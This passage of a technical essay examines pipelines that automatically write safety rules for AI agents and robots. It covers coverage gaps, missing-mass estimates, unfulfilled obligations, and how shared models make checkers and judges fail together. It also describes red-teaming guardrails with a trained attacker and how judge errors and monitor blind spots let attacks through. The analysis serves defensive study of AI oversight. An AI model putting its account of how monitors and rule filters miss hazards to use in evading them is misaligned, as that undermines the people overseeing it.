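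The labels on the household robot's reported precision of 95.56 percent and recall of 70.96 percent are probably swapped. Wang and colleagues also describe the 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall, and it matches 215 of the 225 unseen cases. If the rules also raised 88 false alarms, their precision would be 215/(215 + 88), or 70.96 percent, the figure reported as recall. If the labels are swapped, the rules missed only about one hazard in 23, but about three in ten of their alarms were false.

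Such false alarms can arise when a rule is too broad. Given the vague guideline not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring. The robot therefore could not water a houseplant, which the developers' rule allowed.

In the driving tests, o1 wrote its rules without sample cases. They prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the developers' rules prevented them in all eight. One of o1's rules made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Another applied its speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

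Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a checker could catch many of them whichever model writes the rules. SafeAgentBench, the household benchmark in both studies, already pairs risky tasks with similar safe ones. A checker could test each candidate rule on several variants of a hazard, which would show that the fork rule is too narrow, and on the safe tasks, which would show that the ban on pouring is too broad.

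## Which hazards the rules never cover

A rule set can leave out a hazard for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The evidence may contain no example of the hazard, or the vocabulary may lack terms for it. The generator may never propose a rule for it. If it does, deduplication may discard the rule as a copy of another, or the checker may reject it because it seldom applies. The table shows where each pipeline is most likely to lose a hazard, judging from its design.

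| Pipeline | Likeliest point of loss | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Vocabulary | Hazards that depend on something no predicate records |
| AutoSpec | Vocabulary | Hazards spread over several events, unless a predicate tracks the session's history |
| ICAI | Checker | Principles relevant to less than 10 percent of comparisons |
| ICAI+ | Checker | Principles that apply to too few of the 100 or so test comparisons |
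| Robot constitutions | Generator | Dangers that Gemini does not come up with for a home or office scene |
| SISF | Evidence | Harmful answers that the Adjudicator takes for harmless |
| AIR | Evidence | Incidents that no incident rule describes |

SISF and AIR can learn only from failures they detect. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), Slater points out that SISF learns only which requests to block, not what counts as harm, because the Adjudicator's judgement of harm comes from its earlier training. If the Adjudicator does not recognise some kind of harm, SISF will never write a rule against it, however often it occurs.

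Losses from deduplication are hard to notice, although each of these pipelines has another step where loss is more likely. One rule that Sermanet and colleagues generated from an altered photograph forbids a robot to point a running chainsaw at any living being. One of their merged constitutions has a rule against actions that could harm humans. A model merging the two could reasonably drop the chainsaw rule as redundant. That does no damage if the model applying the constitution recognises the danger, but the chainsaw rule would have helped most when the model doesn't.

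General rules can cover some hazards that have no rule of their own. Sermanet and colleagues built their robot constitutions entirely from rules about images, but the constitutions also improved results on questions drawn from hospital injury reports.

### Rare hazards in a small sample

In one ICAI experiment, Findeis and colleagues generated principles from 65 comparisons. If a hazard occurs in 1 percent of cases, there is about a 52 percent chance (0.99^65) that 65 independent cases would give the generator no example of it to work from. Doubling the sample to 130 would cut that chance to 27 percent.

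Collecting more data does not help a rare principle pass ICAI's default filter, which removes any principle relevant to fewer than 10 percent of comparisons. Suppose a principle is relevant to 2 percent of cases and right every time. In a sample of 65 comparisons, it would have to apply to at least seven to pass, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3,000. In a sample of 1,000, it would apply to about 20 and need 100. The filter ignores what is at stake in each comparison, so it treats a principle that prevents deaths the same as an equally rare one about punctuation.

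ICAI+ lowers the threshold to 2 or 4 percent but estimates relevance from at most 100 comparisons. A principle relevant to exactly 2 percent of cases has a 40 percent chance of applying to fewer than two of the 100, which is below even the 2 percent threshold. ICAI+ can also discard the principle earlier, because Clifford and colleagues let it start discarding after 20 or 50 comparisons.

### Counting severe cases more heavily

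One remedy is to give each case a weight for the severity of the harm. If grave cases have weight w and ordinary cases have weight 1, a principle relevant only to the grave cases, which make up a share r of the total, has a weighted relevance of

rw / (rw + 1 − r).

With r = 0.02, this reaches 10 percent when w is about 5.4. A weight of 6 gives 10.9 percent, so the principle passes. For a hazard found in one case in a thousand, the weight would have to be at least 111.

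Using the same weights in the score can let bad principles through the filter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comparisons involve an answer that explains how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products, and the generator proposes the crude principle "prefer the answer that doesn't mention household chemicals." The principle is right on all 20 of those comparisons and wrong on 100 ordinary ones about laundry and cleaning. ICAI's net score, correct votes minus incorrect ones, is 20 − 100 = −80, so the filter rejects it. If the toxic-gas comparisons get a weight of 6, the score is 120 − 100 = 20, and the principle passes. A model that followed it would pick the worse answer in about 10 percent of ordinary comparisons.

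If grave cases carry a weight of w, a principle can pass the filter with almost w false alarms for each grave case it gets right. At a weight of 111, one correct catch outweighs 110 false alarms, and so does one ordinary case mislabelled as grave.

That trade may be worth making if a miss is that much worse than a false alarm, but the weight should then be based on a judgement about the harm, not chosen to get a rule past a threshold. A more careful remedy is to exempt grave hazards from the relevance threshold and test the principles that cover them on extra dangerous and harmless cases written for the purpose. The precise principle about toxic gas would pass such a test, but the crude one would fail on the laundry questions.

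Neither remedy helps if the hazard is missing from the evidence, because any weight multiplied by zero cases is still zero.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

It is possible to estimate how much a sample has missed without knowing what is missing. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind:

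number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

Suppose a red team records 40 failures of a coding agent and sorts them into nine kinds. Three kinds account for 17, 10 and 5 of the failures, two kinds occurred twice each, and four occurred once each. Dividing the four kinds seen once by the 40 failures gives an estimated chance of about 10 percent that the next failure will be of a kind the team has never seen.

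The kinds seen once matter because they are the ones the team nearly missed. Let p be the probability that a given failure is of some particular kind. The chance that n failures all lack this kind and the next one is of this kind is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that the kind appears exactly once in n + 1 failures is (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n. Dividing by n + 1 gives the first expression again. Adding up over all kinds, the expected share of one-off kinds equals the expected probability of a surprise. (The usual formula divides by n instead of n + 1, which makes little difference.)

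A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds from how many appeared once and how many appeared twice. Here it gives 9 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 13, or about four kinds still unseen. Statisticians generally treat the estimate as a lower bound.

Researchers already apply these estimates to language models, though the papers cited here are not about safety failures. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) use the Good–Turing estimate in arguments about facts that appear only once in a model's training data. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, uses it to estimate how often familiar text is followed by unfamiliar text.

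*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a rule pipeline. It samples items from language models repeatedly and uses the estimate to track how much of what they could produce has not yet appeared. A pipeline could use the same method to decide when its generator has run out of new principles. But the estimate can fall to zero while some hazards remain uncovered, because the model may never propose a rule about them.

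The result also depends on how items are grouped into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* groups items by their wording, so two paraphrases can count as different kinds. This inflates the number of kinds seen only once, which is why the paper treats its novelty estimates as upper bounds. A red team that sorts its failures too coarsely would instead underestimate what it has missed.

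Small samples give imprecise estimates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N independent observations is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true value. At 95 percent confidence, this margin is about 5 percentage points with 10,000 observations and 16 points with 1,000. With 40 it is 83 points, so the guarantee is almost useless. The guarantee allows for the worst case, so the error will usually be smaller.

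For rare and serious hazards, an estimate can be close in percentage points and still mislead. If the true chance of seeing a new kind of failure is 0.1 percent, an estimate of zero is off by only a tenth of a point but wrongly implies that no new kinds remain. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution. The Good–Turing estimate does well when there is a long tail of rare kinds and can fail when rare kinds thin out quickly. It is zero whenever a red team has seen each kind it found at least twice, but a kind that makes up 1 percent of failures has a 67 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 40.

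### Attackers do not sample at random

The estimate assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, the setup used in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), but red teams don't sample that way. If the team in the example had rerun each of its four one-off failures to confirm it and recorded the reruns, it would have 44 failures, no kind seen only once, and an estimate of zero. If its employer paid only for new kinds, it might have recorded nine failures, each of a different kind, for an estimate of 100 percent. The estimate changes even though the team has found the same nine kinds in every case.

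Even a perfectly random red-team sample would not predict what attackers do after release, because attackers look for whatever the rules don't cover. Once rules block the nine known kinds, the attacks that still succeed will mostly be of other kinds. An attacker who finds one can repeat and share it, so a failure too rare for the red team to see may soon account for most successful attacks. The 10 percent figure does not measure how fast that happens.

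The estimate is more useful for accidents. If an agent's users and tasks stay much the same from month to month, its ordinary mistakes are closer to random draws. A high share of kinds of mistake seen only once is then a good reason to keep collecting incidents before trusting the rules.

### Harm from things left undone

Most of these pipelines learn from what a system did, so they can easily overlook harm from what it failed to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a safety-critical action that an agent should have taken but didn't.

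In one example, an agent has to restore missing invoices from an encrypted backup. It needs to decrypt the backup into an ordinary file, which is acceptable. But if it finishes without deleting the file, a later job on the same machine can read customers' financial records. No single event in the session is a mistake, so a rule that looks for bad events has nothing to match. A rule that requires a deletion in every session would not work either, since most sessions never create such a file. The rule has to check whether the agent created the file and then finished the task without deleting it.

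AutoSpec's rules are written in AgentSpec, which could express this because its rules can run when a task ends. But Ma and colleagues explain that AutoSpec's edits never change a rule's trigger, so AutoSpec cannot turn a rule about an action into one about how a task ends. In AIR, Xiao and colleagues tie each incident rule to a tool, but a deletion that never happened involves no tool call. A rule tied to another tool could find the leftover file, but only if the agent used that tool after it should have cleaned up.

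Principles in ordinary language can state a duty more easily. The ASIMOV benchmark includes a question about a school custodian who mops a hallway and leaves without putting up warning signs. In another scene, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and Gemini correctly judged that this broke a generated rule about dealing with fire hazards.

To find out how common the problem is, Feng and colleagues examined coding agents' runs on SusVibes, a benchmark that separately tests whether code works and whether it is secure. They included only runs whose code worked. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then labelled each insecure run as involving a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation or both. The figures are percentages of all the runs examined, and the last column is the second column minus the third.

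| Agent's model | Unsafe | Forbidden action | Unfulfilled obligation | Unsafe without a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.77 | 30.00 | 56.92 | 50.77 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.82 | 33.52 | 45.60 | 42.30 |

By these labels, rules that caught every forbidden action would still miss 63 percent of GLM-5.3's unsafe runs and 56 percent of DeepSeek's. The exact shares depend on how the labelling model separated forbidden actions from unfulfilled obligations, which can be hard to tell apart. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login but no check on the server to reject expired sessions. Feng and colleagues count this as an unfulfilled obligation, but someone else might call it the action of writing an insecure login. Under either label, a rule would have to describe what the code lacks.

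Current models are poor at noticing when an agent has left an obligation unfulfilled. Feng and colleagues built a test of 240 recorded agent runs, half with unfulfilled obligations (2.83 on average) and half with none. Two software engineers checked the labels. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97 percent of the unfulfilled obligations. No model produced a complete and correct list for more than 10 percent of the runs that had any. Three models built as safety guards found at most 5.60 percent, probably because their training had concentrated on forbidden content and actions. Models also found fewer obligations when the agent had taken many steps since the obligation arose.

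Training on examples of unfulfilled obligations helps. The researchers produced 40,000 labelled examples by having GPT-5.6-Sol first decide which obligations an agent would leave unfulfilled and then write a matching session. A small model trained on these found 57.52 percent of the obligations. When it reviewed a coding agent's work just before the agent finished, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 6.5 to 15.1 percent. Simply reminding the agent to recheck for safety problems raised the share to 8.1 percent. A rule pipeline could similarly give its generator sessions in which nothing forbidden happens but something necessary is missing.

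### Aiming red-teaming at thinly covered categories

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, offer a more systematic way to fill gaps in the evidence. They train a monitor that decides before each of an agent's actions whether to let it continue, ask for clarification or stop it. Their method classifies every violation by what rule it broke (12 categories), how the agent erred (10), what harm resulted (10) and where the pressure to misbehave came from (8). Each round of red-teaming then works as follows:

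1. The system counts the verified violations in each category and notes the categories with too few. It also notes where the current monitor makes mistakes.
2. A language model, GPT-5.6, plays specialists in operations, security and social workflows and writes new tasks aimed at those categories and mistakes.
3. The same model turns each task into an unsafe session and a safe twin. The two are identical up to the step where the violation occurs, and then differ in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient.
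4. Another model checks both sessions before they join the training data.

This produced 512 pairs of safe and unsafe sessions, 184 aimed at categories with few examples and 328 at the monitor's mistakes. The share of violations in which an agent misreported or left out something important grew 7.9 times, and the share that originated in an agent's stored memory grew 2.7 times. The safe session in each pair helps prevent false alarms because it covers the same topic as the unsafe one, so a monitor can't tell them apart by topic.

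Adding the new data improved every measure that Gu and colleagues report for this comparison. But they compared it with using no red-teamed data, not with adding 512 pairs on randomly chosen categories, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from targeting particular categories. After the addition, the data still contained almost nothing on environmental harm or faulty governing policies.

Those two gaps are visible because both categories are on the list. The method finds gaps by looking for low counts, so it cannot find a category missing from the list, which has no count at all. The monitor's mistakes don't reveal missing categories either, because the system groups them by the same categories.

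The labelling instructions can also exclude a hazard that the list of categories includes. StepSafe's categories include skipped safety procedures, but the labelling model has to tie every violation to a particular action by the agent. It can label the agent's final response unsafe only if its content causes or enables harm. An agent that leaves the decrypted invoices behind and reports that it has finished would probably be labelled safe under these instructions.

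In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps without starting from a fixed list. They compare a library of safety policies with more than 20,000 agent sessions. If no policy covers a session, they extend an existing one, or write a new one if the session involves a distinct kind of operation. This can reveal a missing category if a session contains an example of it. But a language model wrote the sessions, so the search covers only situations that the model produced. Running the same comparison on sessions recorded in real use would widen the search, but someone would still have to recognise an unfamiliar hazard as a hazard.

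## When the evaluator is not independent of the pipeline

A good final evaluation would expose many of these coverage gaps. It is likely to miss them if the evaluator depends on the same material as the pipeline it measures. That dependence takes four common forms:

- **Shared examples.** The evaluator tests the rules on cases that the generator or checker has already used.
- **Shared models.** The same language model, or a related one, helps to produce the rules and to measure them.
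- **A shared process.** One procedure writes both the rules and the test questions.
- **A reused checker.** The test that filters rules or answers also supplies the final score.

The table applies these categories to the main experiments on each pipeline.

| Pipeline | Generator | Checker | Evaluator | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | Constraint solver | Prolog test on labelled examples | New examples with known answers | None of the four |
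| AutoSpec | ILASP and edit operators | F1 on labelled traces | F1 on labelled traces | Examples and checker, judging by the published counts |
| ICAI | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's votes, compared with human choices | GPT-4o's decisions, compared with human choices on other pairs | Model |
| ICAI+ | One of six models | The same model's votes, compared with human choices | Decisions based on the same model, compared with human choices on other pairs | Model |
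| Robot constitutions (science fiction) | Gemini | Gemini's checks for overlap and ethical problems | Human votes on questions that Gemini wrote | Model and process |
| SISF | GPT-4 Turbo | Format check only | Count of attacks that neither the rules nor GPT-4o stopped | Model family, and GPT-4o's verdicts |
| AIR | GPT-5 | Parser | People's judgements of harm, on the tasks that produced the rules | Examples |

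The overlap matters less in ICAI than in SISF. ICAI uses GPT-4o throughout, but people supply the correct answers, so GPT-4o's output is not scored against its own judgments. In SISF, GPT-4o is both part of the defence under test and the evaluator, which Slater calls "a reliable measurement instrument" for the experiments.

Using the same process to write the rules and the test questions saves work. Sermanet and colleagues report that the counterfactual situations they use to amend robot rules are also useful for writing difficult safety questions. But the questions then miss the same problems the rules miss, as in the science-fiction test.

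Researchers can easily measure the effect of testing rules on the examples used to select them by scoring the same rules on new examples. On the comparisons that Clifford and colleagues used to select ICAI's principles, majority vote scored 69.5 percent and the model judge scored 66.4 percent. On new comparisons, majority vote lost almost nine points and fell behind the judge, so anyone who chose between the two methods using the training scores would have picked the worse one.

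### Preference leakage

Sharing a model can distort an evaluation even when the test questions are new. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when one language model generates training data for a "student" model and a related language model judges the student. They define preference leakage as the inflation of the student's score caused by that relationship. The generator and judge can be related in three ways:

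- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training or by learning from its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, starting from a version with no instruction training to avoid behavior learned from other models. They then compared the trained copies in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions), using the three models that had written the answers as judges.

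Their leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If a student's win rate is w₁ under its own teacher and w₂ under the other student's teacher, its excess is

(w₁ − m) / m, where m = (w₁ + w₂) / 2.

The leakage score is the average excess of the two students. If each student wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40 percent when the other teacher is, the score is 20 percent. The results below are averaged over the two benchmarks.

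| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have had little bias towards their own students, or they may have had the same bias. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so it would be zero if both overrated the same student equally.

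Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Using a more distantly related judge helped a lot. However, the judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker models, so noisier judgements may explain part of the drop.

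The bias seems to come largely from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could identify which of three students wrote each answer with 82.4 percent accuracy. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Leakage was also greater on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics, and many safety judgements are subjective.

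The students in these experiments had trained on thousands of complete answers. When Li and colleagues instead put four sample answers in the student's prompt, the leakage score was −2.7 percent, so they found no leakage. When they trained students on the teachers' preferences between pairs of answers, the score was 5.2 percent. The results therefore apply more directly to constitutions used to produce training data than to rules listed in a prompt, and they have little bearing on rules that an ordinary program enforces.

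### Errors that unrelated models share

A judge from another company is less closely related to the generator, but it may still make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the researchers still found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 between similarity and marks.

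In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Coming from different companies is therefore poor evidence that two models are independent.

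Larger panels do not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

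k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes (1/0.391). The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the judges' errors may have been reasonable interpretations. But the same problem appears on legal questions with a fixed answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

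### How little a second check can add

Suppose a checker and an evaluator each accept 10 percent of bad rules. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of bad rules. But if they make exactly the same errors, the evaluator will catch none of the bad rules that the checker missed, and the full 10 percent will pass both.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the share of bad rules that both accept is

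p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both error rates at 10 percent, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table applies it to 1,000 bad candidate rules, of which the checker lets 100 through.

| Correlation between errors | Bad rules that both accept | Bad survivors that the evaluator catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.26 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.36 | 42 | 58 |
| 0.39 | 45 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

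At Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, the evaluator would miss almost half of the bad rules that got past the checker. At a correlation of 1, it would find nothing wrong with a rule set with 100 bad rules. Nobody has measured these correlations for safety rules, so the middle rows are only illustrations.

The values 0.26 and 0.36 come from experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested how well 15 open models could tell true claims from false ones. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for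 different families.

The formula helps explain why changing model families helped so little. In the example with 10 percent error rates, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of bad rules that both accept from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0 percent. A more accurate evaluator can therefore be a better choice than one that merely comes from a different family, though the gain may be smaller than this because more capable models tend to share more of their errors.

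### Real attacks, outages and judge errors

In red-teaming, an evaluator's mistakes can affect later attacks as well as the final score. Liu, Kemik and colleagues studied this problem at an Australian bank in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026). They trained one model to attack the safety filters around another. In each round, the attacker wrote 12 attacks for each of four goals. For many goals, a language model judged how well the replies complied with a policy, and attacks that produced less compliant replies earned a higher reward. If the judge is wrong, the attacker may learn from an attack that did not work.

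Several problems can make an attack look successful when it is not. The filter may be offline, or a fault may make it let everything through. The judge may mistake a refusal for a violation, or count an attack as a success when it broke a policy other than the one it targeted. In tests of personal-data filters, the attack may leave out the data the filter is supposed to find.

If the target returns nothing or the judge's output is unreadable, Liu and colleagues' system records full compliance so that the failure can't earn a reward. It then excludes the run from training and tracks it separately. Excluding failed runs also affects an attack success rate. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed and 20 fail because the service is down, the rate is 10 percent with the outages included and 12.5 percent without them. Liu and colleagues do not report how often outages occurred in their tests.

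They also found errors by their judge, Claude Opus 4.8. It had scored 274 attacks as successes even though its written explanations suggested that they had missed their goals. One of the researchers reviewed all 274 and confirmed that they were false successes. Because the researchers had searched for suspicious cases, this does not show how common such errors are.

Jev, a model built for making decisions, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes (81.4 percent). In a broader set of attacks, it rejected about a third of those that Opus had counted as successful. Its high rejection rate on the 274 may therefore be partly due to general strictness, but the difference between the two rates suggests that it also detected many of the errors.

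Another result shows why agreement with an existing judge is a poor target. Training a small model called Laya on Opus's verdicts raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7 to 92.3 percent. Liu and colleagues do not report how Laya did on the 274 false successes, so we can't rule out that it learned to repeat Opus's mistakes. They note that agreement on the broader set measures similarity to Opus, not correctness.

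### An audit in four steps

**Readers can recompute the sample sizes from the published figures alone.** A test with M misses and a recall of R contained M/(1 − R) unsafe cases. Rounding can leave more than one possible count, but the precision often shows which is right. For example, Ma and colleagues report one miss and a recall of 0.974 for the expert's rules on code, which fits either 38 or 39 unsafe traces. With 31 false alarms, the reported precision of 0.544 fits only 38.

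This arithmetic can reveal results that come from different test sets, cases missing from a total, or a "held-out" set as large as the whole dataset. It can't detect a model or process shared by the pipeline and its evaluator, because a biased evaluation can have consistent numbers. The recall formula also can't be used to work out the sample size when there are no misses.

An auditor can test the checker by sending the evaluator a random sample of unfiltered candidate rules and comparing their scores with those of the rules that passed the checker. If the scores are about the same, either the checker adds little or the evaluator cannot tell good rules from bad ones. If the rules that passed score higher, the checker may be working, but it may also share the evaluator's mistakes. For instance, if both favour wordy rules, the checker will tend to pass them and the evaluator will tend to score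 them highly, whether or not they are better.

When the checker also blocks answers in deployment, the auditor should count the attacks the rules stop by themselves to see how much they contribute. Slater gave SISF 41 attacks that another filter, Llama Guard 4, had missed. SISF stopped them all, but its rules blocked only five, and GPT-4o, the checker, caught the other 36. Counting the rules' blocks doesn't show how many harmless requests they would also block.

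An auditor can test whether the judge favours rules from a related model by comparing it with a judge from a different model family. The auditor should first run the original judge twice to see how much its verdicts vary. A model sometimes contradicts its own earlier verdicts, so a different result from the new judge is not necessarily a sign of leakage. Next, both judges should score the pipeline's rules and a comparison set, such as rules written by experts. If the pipeline's advantage shrinks under the new judge, the original judge may have favoured rules from a related model. If the advantage stays the same, the two judges may still share an error.

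Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without human labels. The auditor gives two judges a claim and its opposite, such as "this session broke the rule" and "this session did not break the rule". If both judges accept both claims, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the judges' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both judges accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one judge accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which no test for contradictions can distinguish from a correct verdict.

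**A test on separately collected, human-labelled cases** is the most expensive step, but it is the only one that can detect all four forms of dependence. People who have not seen the rules should gather the cases from a source the pipeline never used, such as recorded sessions from real users, and label each one without seeing a model's verdict. A large fall in the score would be a reason to distrust the original evaluation, although it could also mean that the new cases are harder.

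Separate cases still can't reveal a hazard that none of them contains, and a few hundred cases will provide little evidence about rare hazards. People also make mistakes, so several people should label each case independently, and the auditor should report how often they disagree. The count of 274 false successes at the bank, for example, is based on one person's review.

Auditors can also use human labels to test ways of correcting a biased judge. Li and colleagues used them to show that GPT-4 made errors in favour of its own students 17.8 percentage points more often than against them. Changing the judge's prompt did not help (18.3 points), but adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Cases used for the adjustment are no longer independent, so the auditor needs fresh ones to test the corrected judge.

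## How selection distorts the surviving rules

A checker that judges 90 percent of candidates correctly can still leave a rule set in which half the rules are bad. The share of bad rules depends on the checker's error rates and on what fraction of the candidates were good.

### The share of good rules among survivors

Suppose a share p of the candidates are good rules, and the checker passes good candidates at rate T and bad ones at rate F. The share of survivors that are good is then

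pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

If a pipeline generates 400 candidates with p = 0.1, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the checker passes 36 of the 40 good candidates and 36 of the 360 bad ones, so half of the 72 survivors are bad. Generating 4,000 candidates would produce 720 survivors, and half of those would be bad too, because the share of bad survivors depends only on p, T and F.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a candidate is good are p/(1 − p), and the check multiplies them by T/F. Here the odds start at 1 to 9, and the check multiplies them by 9, which makes them even. If T stayed at 0.9, F would have to fall to about 0.011 to get nine good survivors for every bad one. These numbers are invented because the published results on the seven pipelines don't include all three rates.

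### Generating until something passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found this limit in computer programs. They had language models write many programs for each of several hundred short coding tasks. They checked each program with the task's original unit tests, which compare its outputs on sample inputs with the right answers. They then used a much larger set of tests to find which of the passing programs were correct.

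Some wrong programs passed because the original tests covered too few cases. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and one model's program also converted them to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they didn't expose the error. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes without raising the chance that a passing program is correct. For several weaker models, a passing program was correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let them match GPT-4o's accuracy.

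Differences in task difficulty make the problem worse. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, is right on 87 percent of attempts at easy tasks and 13 percent at hard ones, and that a quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. By the survivor formula, a passing program is right 96 percent of the time on an easy task and 37 percent on a hard one. About 58 percent of the tasks are easy, but among tasks where the first attempt fails the tests, only 17 percent are. So the more attempts fail before a program passes, the less likely it is to be right. In one comparison of four models, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best policy for every model was to stop after five attempts or fewer.

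These checkers were unit tests for code, and the researchers assumed that the tests never reject a correct program. A language model's judgment of a rule is less reliable. Rule pipelines also generate until something passes. ICAI+, for example, keeps proposing principles until it has 50. If a pipeline kept generating until it had a rule for every hazard, it would probably accept bad rules most often for the hazards where good rules are hardest to write.

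### When repeated checking helps

An obvious response is to run the checker several times and take a majority vote. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact condition under which this backfires. Let T₁ and F₁ be the pass rates with one check, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates with a majority of k checks. The share of good survivors depends on the checker only through F/T, so repeated checking lowers it when

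Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60 percent of wrong candidates each pass three quarters of all checks, and the rest pass one check in 20. A single check accepts 47 percent of the wrong candidates. Requiring a majority of a very large number of checks raises this to 60 percent, because candidates that usually pass a single check always pass the majority. The effect on the share of survivors that are right depends on how the right candidates perform. Suppose 40 percent of all candidates are right (p = 0.4). If nine tenths of these pass every check and the rest pass none, repeating the checks accepts no more of them, and the share falls from 56 to 50 percent. But if every right candidate passes 60 percent of checks, repetition raises their acceptance rate T from 0.6 to 1, and the share rises from 46 to 53 percent.

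Both outcomes occur in real data. Iyengar used published verdicts by eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each check used one of the eight models, chosen at random.

| Effect of nine checks instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
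| Average limit on the share of accepted answers that are right | stays at 72% | rises from 57% to 64% |
| Change in measured success, in percentage points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so the extra checks didn't help. A bad rule that most models rate as sensible would probably survive repeated voting too. A developer can estimate both ratios from a small set of human-labelled candidates before running repeated checks.

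### When survivors shape the next candidates

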